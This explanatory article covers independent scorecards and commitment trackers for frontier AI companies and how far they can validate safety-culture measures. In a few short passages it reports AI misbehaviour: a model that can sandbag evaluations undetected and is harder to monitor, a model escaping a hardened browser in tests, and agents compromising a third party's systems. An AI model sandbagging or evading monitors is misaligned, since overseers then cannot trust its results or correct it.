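# Independent watchdog scorecards and commitment trackers for frontier AI companies

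## What these scorecards are and why culture researchers want them

Frontier AI companies, often called labs, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A handful of small nonprofits, academics and individual researchers publish assessments of how these companies handle the risks of their models. They work from public evidence, including company policies, test reports, blog posts and news coverage. A scorecard is a published table that rates several companies on the same items. A commitment tracker is a published record of what companies promised and whether they did it.

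Most of the sites share a layout. Companies stand in the columns and practices or promises in the rows, and each cell holds a score, usually with a reason and a link to the evidence. AI Lab Watch, the scorecard that Stein-Perlman (2025) ran on his own, has seven columns: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. Its row on safety research runs from 70% for Anthropic down to 0% for xAI, and a click on a cell opens the details. Each item on which a scorer rates a company is an indicator. (Some of the sites write "criterion" instead, but in the theory of measurement that word has another meaning.)

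The sites differ in what they score. AI Lab Watch rates companies against actions that its author thinks they ought to take, whether or not they agreed to them. The Seoul Commitment Tracker, from The Midas Project (2025), a small nonprofit, grades companies on promises they made at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. The nonprofit SaferAI rates the quality of companies' written safety policies, as in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which covers twelve of them. Watchtower, also from The Midas Project, is a running, dated list of cases in which a company changed a safety policy or appears to have broken one.

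A company can do well on one of these and badly on another, because it may have made few commitments to break, or may have written an excellent policy that it doesn't follow. In February 2026, for example, a watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and in doing so a new Californian law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

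### Safety frameworks and system cards

Most scoring draws on two kinds of company document. The first is the safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), promising to publish and follow a safety framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

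Frameworks began as voluntary but are no longer entirely so. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework and comply with it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces New York's RAISE Act and parts of European regulation to the same voluntary frameworks.

A typical framework centers on capability thresholds, each paired with a safeguard. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a goal.

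On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had crossed that line. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and, separately, chained several flaws in an operating system to take full control of it. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and at first restricted the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It released Astra two days after the announcement.

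OpenAI wrote the threshold, organised the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough. AI companies normally do all three themselves, which is the main reason outsiders score them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, Gallagher argues that companies that set their own rules and judge their own compliance will predictably loosen both under commercial pressure. She adds that the new laws give frameworks legal weight but still let the companies decide what the frameworks say and check their own compliance.

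The other document is the system card, or model card, which a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. It covers what the company reports having done for that model, whereas a framework sets out what the company intends to do in general. System cards can include unwelcome findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the card for GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model had become harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to evade oversight, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. A scorer would want to credit OpenAI for publishing that result while also showing concern about it, and a single percentage is a poor way to express both.

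### Safety culture and how to check a measure of it

Such documents don't show how people inside a company behave when a deadline conflicts with a safety test. That depends on safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk in daily work. The term comes from the nuclear industry. *Measuring Safety Culture Using an Integrative Approach* traces it to the 1986 report of the meeting that reviewed the Chernobyl accident. Of the many definitions since, the most widely cited, according to *Assessment of the perceived safety culture in the petrochemical industry in Japan*, is a British one from 1993, based on the values, attitudes, competencies and patterns of behaviour of individuals and groups. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* focuses on a commitment by leaders and staff "to emphasize safety over competing goals".

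*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, recommends that auditors assess not only whether a company has safety policies but also whether it looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident. This requires a way to measure culture, such as a survey, an interview scheme or a set of behavioural indicators.

If staff at one company agree much more strongly than staff at another with the questionnaire item "people here can raise safety concerns", the first company may have the better culture, or its staff may be more loyal, more optimistic, or more worried about who will read their answers. The questionnaire alone can't show which explanation is right, so the researcher needs a validation criterion, an outside variable that the measure should agree with or predict if it measures what it is meant to.

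Two sorts of agreement count as evidence. Criterion validity is agreement with an outcome, such as accidents. Convergent validity is agreement with another measure of the same thing. Researchers usually express both as a correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 (one variable falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they rise together). Take five invented power plants:

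| Plant | Survey score (0–100) | Incidents in the following year | Outside interviewers' rating (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 65 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 70 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 75 | 6 | 8 |
| E | 80 | 2 | 7 |

Plants with better survey scores had fewer incidents (a correlation of about −0.92), which is evidence of criterion validity. The survey scores also correlate with the interviewers' ratings at 0.80, which is evidence of convergent validity. Five plants would be far too few to rely on in practice. The incident data are stronger evidence because the interviewers' ratings could have the same errors as the survey. If friendly managers impress both interviewers and employees, the two measures will agree but both will be wrong about safety.

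Published studies do not always distinguish criterion validity from convergent validity. *Development of a patient safety care activity scale for clinical nurses*, a Korean study, reports a correlation of 0.51 between a new scale and an established survey of hospital safety culture as criterion validity. *Validity and Reliability of a Korean Version of the ConCom Safety Management* does the same with a correlation of 0.76, and cites 0.40 to 0.80 as the recommended range. Both correlations compare one questionnaire with another, so the evidence is closer to convergent validity.

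Culture researchers have better data on established high-risk industries, where organizations keep records. Aviation authorities collect incident reports. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight of Safety Culture* (Morrow, Thompson and colleagues, 2014) describes how the US nuclear regulator tracks inspection findings that point to cultural problems, follows trends in the allegations it receives, and runs graded assessments of culture. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) could therefore study safety culture and safety performance together across US nuclear power operations, in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, describes a smaller example in which analysts compared a site's 2017 and 2020 staff survey results with its own performance indicators and found some significant correlations.

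Even so, the link between culture and safety is less well established than its popularity suggests. An earlier background report for the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards found that many people believed culture contributes to safe operation, but that empirical evidence was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones.

AI companies have had incidents but no catastrophes to count. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised a third party's systems while running a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks and greatly expanding its monitoring. But the number of disclosed incidents would be a poor outcome variable. A company that monitors more closely will find more incidents, and a company with an open culture will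 publish more of what it finds, so the company with the healthiest culture could disclose the most incidents.

Hospitals have a similar difficulty. *Development and applicability of Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture*, a Japanese study, found that twelve dimensions of culture correlated at 0.23 to 0.58 with the overall safety grade that staff gave, but their correlations with the number of adverse events staff had reported were all very small. One plausible reason is that the number of reports depends on both how often something goes wrong and how willing people are to report it.

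Scorecards interest culture researchers because outsiders produce them, they cover several companies at once, and anybody can read them. A scorecard is mostly another judgement of how seriously a company takes safety, not an outcome, so agreement between a survey and a scorecard would be evidence of convergent validity. A well-documented breach of a company's own policy is closer to an outcome, and a list of breaches might support a modest claim to criterion validity.

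### What a good validation criterion needs

The variable has to be relevant to safety culture, and many indicators are only indirectly relevant. For example, AI Lab Watch scores companies on protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from the most capable state-backed hackers. That score depends heavily on money and engineering. An indicator of whether staff can speak up about risks is much more directly relevant.

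A scorecard has to be reliable, meaning that two competent scorers with the same evidence would give about the same score. Stein-Perlman describes his own scores and weights as "largely judgment calls" and endorses the words on his site more than the numbers. Unreliable scores weaken the correlation that a validation study can expect to find. The expected correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If culture and scorecard truly correlate at 0.6, and the survey has a reliability of 0.8 and the scorecard 0.5, the expected result is 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.38. A researcher could easily blame the survey for this low correlation when the scorecard is mainly responsible.

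A culture measure and the safety score it is compared with can overlap without anyone noticing. In the Japanese hospital study, the safety grade is an item on the same questionnaire as the culture questions, so the same person answered both in the same mood. That alone would push the correlation up. With AI companies, the overlap is more likely to come from documents. If a culture measure and a scorecard both give points for the same published whistleblowing policy, part of any agreement between them comes from counting that policy in both.

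Scores also have to vary between companies. AI Lab Watch's row on preparing for models that scheme (pretend to share their developers' aims while working against them) has one company at 8%, one at 4%, one at 3% and four at 2%. Scores this close together can hardly show whether a survey ranks companies correctly, though they may fairly describe the industry. Yes-or-no indicators have the same weakness. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories of the Seoul commitments with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Having published a framework therefore separates some signatories from others, but it doesn't help compare Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which all have one.

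Last, the score needs a date, preferably one close to the survey's. Anthropic's (2023) version history page for its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, lists eight versions up to May 2026, four of them from that year. Version 3.0, of February 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite, and Gallagher reports that it dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. System cards change too. OpenAI (2026) added material to the GPT-6 Astra card twice in the month of its release. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force. A researcher who surveyed Anthropic's staff in June 2026 and compared their answers with the scorecard's last edition (an edition is one dated release) would be using a score for a policy that the company had since replaced.

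## AI Lab Watch: scoring companies against recommended actions

Before he built AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman took part in a rapid group review of AI companies' safety policies. On 27 October 2023, shortly before its AI Safety Summit, the British government published 42 best practices for frontier AI companies. Six companies released their safety policies the same day, at the government's request. The review, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the policies with the practices. Fifteen researchers gave a company 2 points for a practice it met, 1 for a practice it might have met and 0 for one it failed. Anthropic scored highest, with 82% of the 84 possible points, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft (75% each), OpenAI (74%), Amazon (58%) and Meta (48%).

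These scores depended a good deal on how each company wrote its reply. Anthropic lost most of its points on data controls, apparently because it misread a question about training data as one about users' data. Amazon lost points for what its short reply left out. All six companies met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers suspected the government had worded too vaguely.

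### A one-man site

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He called it a beta version and asked readers for corrections, better indicators, collaborators and an institution that might house it.

When a reader asked what the site was for, he said the original goal had involved getting attention, but some weeks before the launch he had realised he was not on track to get it. He published anyway, largely to learn from the feedback whether to continue and with what aim. He thought a version designed for attention would have to be simpler and different in other ways, and he expected someone else to make one soon.

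Some readers thought the scorecard could be useful even without a large audience. One pointed out that people who worry about catastrophic AI risk are often accused of favouring Anthropic for social reasons, and that many of them can't say exactly how Anthropic differs from OpenAI. A table of concrete differences would give them better evidence for their arguments. Another reader warned against treating the scores as absolute, because a company can rank first and still present a risk that reasonable people would find unacceptable.

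The critic who went into the most detail thought the list was too idiosyncratic to put social pressure on companies. He objected that it was presented as covering extreme risks in general but mostly addressed one, AI systems escaping human control. He also found double counting. A company earned points under "training" for having someone work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check themselves), and the same work was likely to earn points under two alignment headings. Stein-Perlman thanked him and disputed some of the facts. Double counting can distort the total score, because research that earns points in three places may count three times as much as the scorecard's author intended.

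### The 2025 rebuild

Stein-Perlman replaced the scorecard in May 2025. *I made a new safety scorecard*, a post in his AI Lab Watch newsletter, reports that he redid the content from scratch. Lightcone, which runs the LessWrong forum, designed a new layout in which readers can open a row to see how a category works or a column to see one company's record. At the same time, he announced a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, about companies' tests for dangerous capabilities.

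The rebuild also dropped internal governance from the site's scoring categories, which now number seven. In the 2024 edition, by the critic's estimate, that category gave about 30% of its points for whistleblower policies and 20% for not using non-disparagement agreements (contracts that stop departing staff from criticising the company).

AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do*, which Stein-Perlman wrote between the two editions, suggests why. It lists the actions he thinks companies should put first, and most of them reappear as categories in the rebuilt scorecard. A good process for staff to escalate safety concerns appears only in a footnote, among actions he calls less important or more speculative. The main list does include encouraging staff to discuss their views on risk, inside the company and in public, but the new table has no separate row for that either. This is a loss for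 culture researchers, since these were some of the indicators closest to safety culture.

A reader of the 2024 edition had instead asked for a row on transparency, including whether a company tells the public enough to judge its safety culture. Stein-Perlman asked what a company could publish to demonstrate that, and said he preferred indicators that need few judgement calls. The reader first suggested publishing the results of anonymous surveys of employees' attitudes to safety.

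The scorecard has no row for lobbying either. The critic who wrote about the site in detail in 2024 had argued that companies' behaviour towards legislation distinguished them better than most of what it scored. Stein-Perlman collected the evidence on a separate resource page, which he summarised in *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025). It records that Anthropic supported SB 53, that OpenAI opposed it, and that Meta called it a step in the right direction after the legislature passed it. Two other pages list companies' commitments and their lapses of integrity, which also don't count towards the scores.

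### How an action becomes a score

Each indicator starts as a recommendation. Stein-Perlman asks what a responsible company should do on its own, even if that somewhat weakens its competitive position, and then looks for public information on whether each company does it. The recommendations can be demanding. On security, he accepts that companies don't yet need defences against the best-resourced state hackers, but he wants them to be able to put such defences in place within about three months by the time AI can greatly accelerate AI research. A company that could do this only by practically halting its research would not qualify.

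Stein-Perlman groups related indicators into categories, which combine into the overall score. He weights both indicators and categories by how important they currently are for safety and by how much a company's result reveals about what it is really doing. A vital practice that outsiders can barely observe may therefore get a modest weight. A reader who sees only the final weight can't tell how much each factor contributed. Planning, for example, has the lowest weight of the seven categories, 6%, which could mean that Stein-Perlman considers plans unimportant or that he considers published plans a poor guide to real ones.

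For one indicator in the 2024 edition, Stein-Perlman held that a company should have a process for staff to escalate safety concerns, and a way for staff and outsiders to raise concerns about its risk policy with the board, anonymously if they wish. For Anthropic, the public evidence was a line in the Responsible Scaling Policy that committed the company to implement a policy for reporting non-compliance. The line did not show whether a process already existed or whether it was independent of management.

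Stein-Perlman had sent the companies a list of such questions about a week before he published them. According to his *Questions for labs* (2024), he failed to reach Microsoft and got almost nothing from the rest. One person replied in a personal capacity but did not address any of the questions. After publication, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic wrote to him with corrections, saying that the company had recently formalised its reporting policy, that the policy met the indicator, and that the next version of the Responsible Scaling Policy would describe it. Stein-Perlman updated the site in response to this and other feedback from Hatfield-Dodds, and Anthropic's overall score rose from 45% to 48%.

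The three points cover all the corrections he accepted, so how many of them came from the reporting policy is unknown. No other company had sent him substantive corrections by then. A company that replies can therefore score higher than a silent one with the same practices. The evidence for the policy was an employee's assurance that it existed. The indicator does not cover whether Anthropic's staff trusted the policy enough to use it, which a culture survey would measure.

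Risk assessment has the largest weight in the 2025 edition, at 27%. Companies should test whether their models have dangerous capabilities, or how close they are to having them, and should prepare to check whether models will behave well when the stakes are high. All three leading companies publish such tests, yet none scored above 44%. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* helps to explain the low marks. In it, Stein-Perlman accepts that the companies run tests but complains that they rarely explain why the results mean a model is safe.

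His example for OpenAI is o3, which did so well on one of four biology tests that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated, and which matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that the model was still below its threshold for dangerous biological capability, without saying what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic published thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

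He also thinks the companies underestimate their models because they don't try hard enough to get the best performance out of them. Outside researchers who repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods raised the result on one set from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. A reader learns much more from these specific, checkable complaints than from DeepMind's 29% in the risk assessment row.

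### The scores

The table shows AI Lab Watch's scores and weights on 13 July 2025, as percentages. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. If he had changed a score in the first five rows by then, an arrow points to the new score.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
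| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 → 34 | 1 → 6 | 1 → 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 → 4 | 8 | 2 → 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 → 70 | 56 → 52 | 37 → 35 | 28 → 25 | 0 | 15 → 13 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 → 14 | 4 | 5 → 9 | 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
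| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall, July** | | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The overall score is a weighted average of the category scores. For Anthropic in July, it is 0.27 × 44 + 0.21 × 3 + 0.14 × 68 + 0.12 × 12 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.08 × 35 + 0.06 × 14, or 27.47, which the site shows as 27. The same weights reproduce the published totals for the other companies except DeepSeek, which comes to 1.5 where the site has 1. The category scores in the table are rounded, which is enough to account for the difference.

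Some of the score changes between July and September probably came from changes to the scoring. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft each lost two to four points on safety research. It is more likely that Stein-Perlman adjusted an indicator or its weight than that four companies cut back their research within a few weeks. xAI's rise in risk assessment is easier to connect to events, because the company published its first model card and a risk framework that summer. Stein-Perlman called the framework "dreadful" in the title of a newsletter issue listed in Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*.

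The near-zero scores on security need careful interpretation because outsiders can see little of a company's defences. They measure preparation for a level of security that no company needs yet, so a company with good security today could still score zero. According to another issue in the same listing, the companies' published policies aim for a lower level than this even once their models are powerful.

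A category's weight is also a poor indicator of how much it affects the ranking. Scheming has the second-largest weight, 21%, but in July every company scored between 2% and 8% on it, so it could separate two companies by at most 1.3 points overall. Safety research has a weight of only 14%, but its scores ranged from 0% to 68%, a difference of 9.5 points overall. Risk assessment could make a difference of nearly 12 points. Anthropic got 21 of its 27 points from safety research and risk assessment. The overall ranking therefore largely reflects which companies test their models and publish safety research.

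### What happens when the weights change

The weights are one man's judgement, so it's worth checking which results depend on them. A reader asked for such a check in 2024, and Stein-Perlman put the scores into a spreadsheet that anyone could copy and alter. The simplest check is to weight all seven categories equally, then drop one and see what changes. The September columns below keep the July scores for information sharing and planning.

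| Company | Site's weights, July | Equal weights, July | Equal, no planning, July | Equal weights, September | Equal, no planning, September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 27.5 | 25.6 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 28.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 21.0 | 20.1 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 18.5 |
| OpenAI | 17.4 | 15.4 | 18.0 | 16.1 | 18.8 |
| Meta | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| xAI | 2.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 6.2 |

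Weighting the categories equally barely changes the top three. But if the planning category is also dropped, OpenAI passes Google DeepMind on the September scores, 18.8 to 18.5. It doesn't pass DeepMind on the July scores, or on the September scores if the remaining six categories keep Stein-Perlman's own weights, which put DeepMind ahead 20.1 to 19.5. Moving ten percentage points of weight from safety research to information sharing would also have put OpenAI ahead in July, and a reasonable person could prefer either set of weights.

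Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI in all seven rows, so no choice of weights can reverse their order. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind does depend on the weights, since DeepMind scored higher on scheming, security and planning, but only a large shift towards those three would overturn it.

Lower in the ranking, Meta beats xAI under the site's weights. With equal weights, they tie in July and xAI leads in September, by 5.3 to 4.7. That lead depends on one category, information sharing, where xAI has 28% and Meta has 0%. Without that category, xAI would average 1.5 and Meta 5.5. Meta's score is nearly as lopsided, because about 85% of its July total came from safety research. A two-point difference between companies like these is almost no evidence of which has the better safety culture.

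### The dispute over publishing numbers

Stein-Perlman had invited criticism of the rebuilt site's scores, and it came as soon as the site appeared. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Hatfield-Dodds, whose employer had scored highest, asked why the site then had so many numbers and displayed them so prominently.

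Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He thought they conveyed a lot of information that a more cautious presentation would lose, and he knew of no good way to de-emphasize them while keeping their value.

Another reader, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown of each company's position but called it silly to give "a score based on guesswork". Other readers heavily downvoted the comment. He then asked them to explain what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, but nobody in the thread did.

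A company's AI Lab Watch score is the share of the available points it earned, so 100% would mean that it did everything on Stein-Perlman's list to his satisfaction. The percentage therefore depends on the list at least as much as on the company. Microsoft earned 75% in the 2023 review, which compared its own policy document with the British government's list of practices. In July 2025 it earned 3% against Stein-Perlman's list. The size of that drop is very weak evidence about whether Microsoft became less careful in between. The same is true of Anthropic's drop from 82% in the review to 48% on the first AI Lab Watch and 27% on the second.

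The scoring method doesn't ensure that a rise from 10% to 20% represents as much extra safety as a rise from 60% to 70%. A correlation coefficient treats the two rises as equal, so a researcher who correlates these scores with a culture survey is assuming they are equal, which Stein-Perlman does not assume.

The LessWrong user habryka, who did some of the site's design, described a more modest purpose for the scores, which was to help visitors find their way through a huge amount of prose. The scores sort the prose into categories and show where to look, usually where the companies differ most or where a score is unusually high or low. Another reader found it especially useful to be able to open each cell. These are good reasons to use the scores as an index to the written evidence, and the site works well that way, but they don't justify copying the bottom row into a data set without the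 text.

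## Grading companies on their public promises

AI Lab Watch judged companies against one man's recommendations, so a company with a low score could fairly reply that it had never agreed to them. The main attraction of a commitment tracker is that a company can't say this about its own promises. But governments and companies word promises so that everyone can sign them, and a scorer usually has to turn them into tests before grading anyone on them.

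The central promise from Seoul was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France. A scorer would first separate timing from content, because a company could publish a framework on time and fill it with minor risks. The deadline is clear, since the summit opened on 10 February 2025. Deciding what evidence counts is harder. A finished document on the company's website clearly counts, but a scorer might reject a draft, or a spokesperson's assurance that an internal policy exists. A yes or no suits the date of publication, while "focused on severe risks" is a matter of degree and may call for a grade. Two careful scorers could therefore reach different results for the same company.

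### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The text has eight numbered paragraphs and is reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The table summarizes each promise, with a suggestion of what an outsider could look for.

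| Paragraph | What the companies promised | What an outsider could look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Test results dated before release |
| II | Set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples | Thresholds, an explanation and examples in the framework |
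| III | Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights | A safeguard for each threshold |
| IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it | A written procedure that includes stopping |
| V | Keep investing in their ability to do all this | Revisions that improve the framework |
| VI | Adhere to paragraphs I to V, and assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Named roles, but hardly ever whether the resources are sufficient |
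| VII | Be open about how they carry out the commitments, with exceptions | Published reports on the framework's use |
| VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it | A statement on outside involvement |

Companies can meet paragraphs II, III, IV and VIII mostly through written statements, which anyone can check by reading the framework. A company that involves no outsiders could even satisfy paragraph VIII by saying so. The other paragraphs are commitments to act, so reading the framework isn't enough to check them. For example, a framework can include a promise to test every model before release, but only the company's releases show whether it keeps that promise. Paragraph VI is the closest to safety culture because it covers who is responsible for safety and whether they have what they need. It is also among the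 hardest to check from outside.

Only the framework had a deadline. The other promises continue indefinitely, so a verdict from February 2025 could cover what the companies had written but very little of how they would apply it.

The text also allows companies to withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, though they should still share it with trusted parties such as their governments. They may also change their approach if they publish an update with their reasons. A scorer therefore can't treat every weakened framework as a broken promise. This mattered in July 2026, when reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety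 pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Graders also need to date the list of signatories they use, because it has grown. The UK government added further organisations to its web page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Holding them to the same deadline as companies that had signed nearly nine months earlier would be harsh. The Midas Project's tracker avoided this problem by grading only the original sixteen signatories.

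### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's executive director, released the tracker on the day the frameworks were due. It recorded whether each company had publicly fulfilled each part of the promise and gave the companies letter grades.

The Midas Project found that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had fallen short on at least one component. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

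These figures imply that six companies had publicly fulfilled every component and still earned no better than a B-. The Midas Project complained that the thresholds were vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, so it seems to have treated vagueness mainly as a flaw in quality. A stricter scorer could have treated it as a failure to keep the promise, because the Seoul text ends with the requirement that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which is impossible if a threshold is too vague.

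At least four of the ten companies that fell short avoided an F. Most of the Fs probably went to companies that had published nothing. The six original signatories missing from METR's later list of frameworks are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

Meta is a more interesting case because it had published a framework and still fell short. A framework can fall short by listing dangerous capabilities without explaining how the company chose its thresholds, or by describing safeguards without a procedure for when they fail. It can also include all the expected headings but cancel the promise in a subordinate clause.

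Johnston found two examples of this in frameworks that Meta and Google published shortly before the deadline. Meta promised to protect a dangerous model against hacking and theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston wrote that, with a disclaimer like that, a company could just as safely promise a million-dollar cheque to anyone who asked. Google described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and its own adoption of them could depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

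Google's reason for its condition was that some safeguards do much less good if only one company applies them, because a customer who wants a dangerous capability can get it from a competitor. This is a serious argument about what an AI company should do, but the commitments Google had signed make no exception for cost or for the behaviour of rivals, either in paragraph IV or in paragraph III's requirement for security controls. Johnston thought publishing such intentions was still worthwhile and might help lawmakers turn them into rules later. He objected to counting them as commitments, but would have accepted them if the companies had labelled them as intentions.

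Both clauses make scoring harder, but Meta's is worse. Outsiders can see, at least roughly, whether other companies have published similar protocols, so they could one day tell that Google's condition had been met and that Google had no excuse. Whether a security measure is commercially practicable depends on costs that only Meta knows and on how much it is willing to pay, so it's hard to think of any event that would prove Meta had broken its promise.

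The Midas Project also credited many of the policies, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously or deceive their developers. But Johnston found both compliance and quality much worse than he had hoped. Some people had expected frameworks to make companies compete on safety, and others had expected a variety of experiments from which governments could pick the best. Johnston saw little urgency, and thought the policies differed mostly in how vague they were.

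He also warned readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them "one opinionated take" on how good the written commitments were and, where there was evidence, how well companies had carried them out. Because each letter grade combines the two, readers can't tell how much each contributed. A company with a strong policy and one known lapse could get the same grade as a company with a mediocre policy that hasn't yet been tested.

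### The White House commitments study

The Seoul signatories also affirmed eight existing good practices, which closely follow eight commitments that many of them had already made to the White House. Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The most thorough attempt to score companies on these commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford.

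The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, keeping as close as they could to the original wording. In the seventh commitment, for example, the companies promise to empower their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product), advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children, and each of these became an indicator. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found public documents that were enough to show it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. They published all 480 scores for the 16 companies, each with a reason and any source they had used.

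Such short phrases are still open to interpretation, so Wang and colleagues wrote a rule for each indicator and refined the rules when they disagreed about a case. To get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team and show that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. To get the point for sharing information with governments, it needed a lasting arrangement for passing on nonpublic information, and testifying before the Senate did not count.

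The researchers accepted only what a company had published itself, not leaks, news reports or outside analysis, so that each company would control its own score. After collecting the main documents by hand, they asked Perplexity, an AI search service, the same question about every company and indicator, and checked the pages it returned. The cutoff was 31 December 2024. Some months earlier, Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, had instead asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Her method can bring out unpublished facts, but it relies on short answers that companies wrote for the press.

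The July 2023 version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the best at the time, such as GPT-4. Read strictly, it imposed no obligations on a signatory whose new models were weaker than that. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. The researchers sensibly scored each company on its flagship model, which at the cut-off was o1 for OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic.

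Two of the researchers scored all 480 cells independently, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four authors then discussed the other 117 to agree on a score. The paper calls this substantial agreement, which is a little generous for a yes-or-no scale. If both scorers gave a 1 about as often as the final table does, 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half the cells (50.2%) by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, would then be (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That is usually labelled moderate agreement. Discussion presumably improved the final scores, but it doesn't show that a second team would have reached the same scores on those 117 cells.

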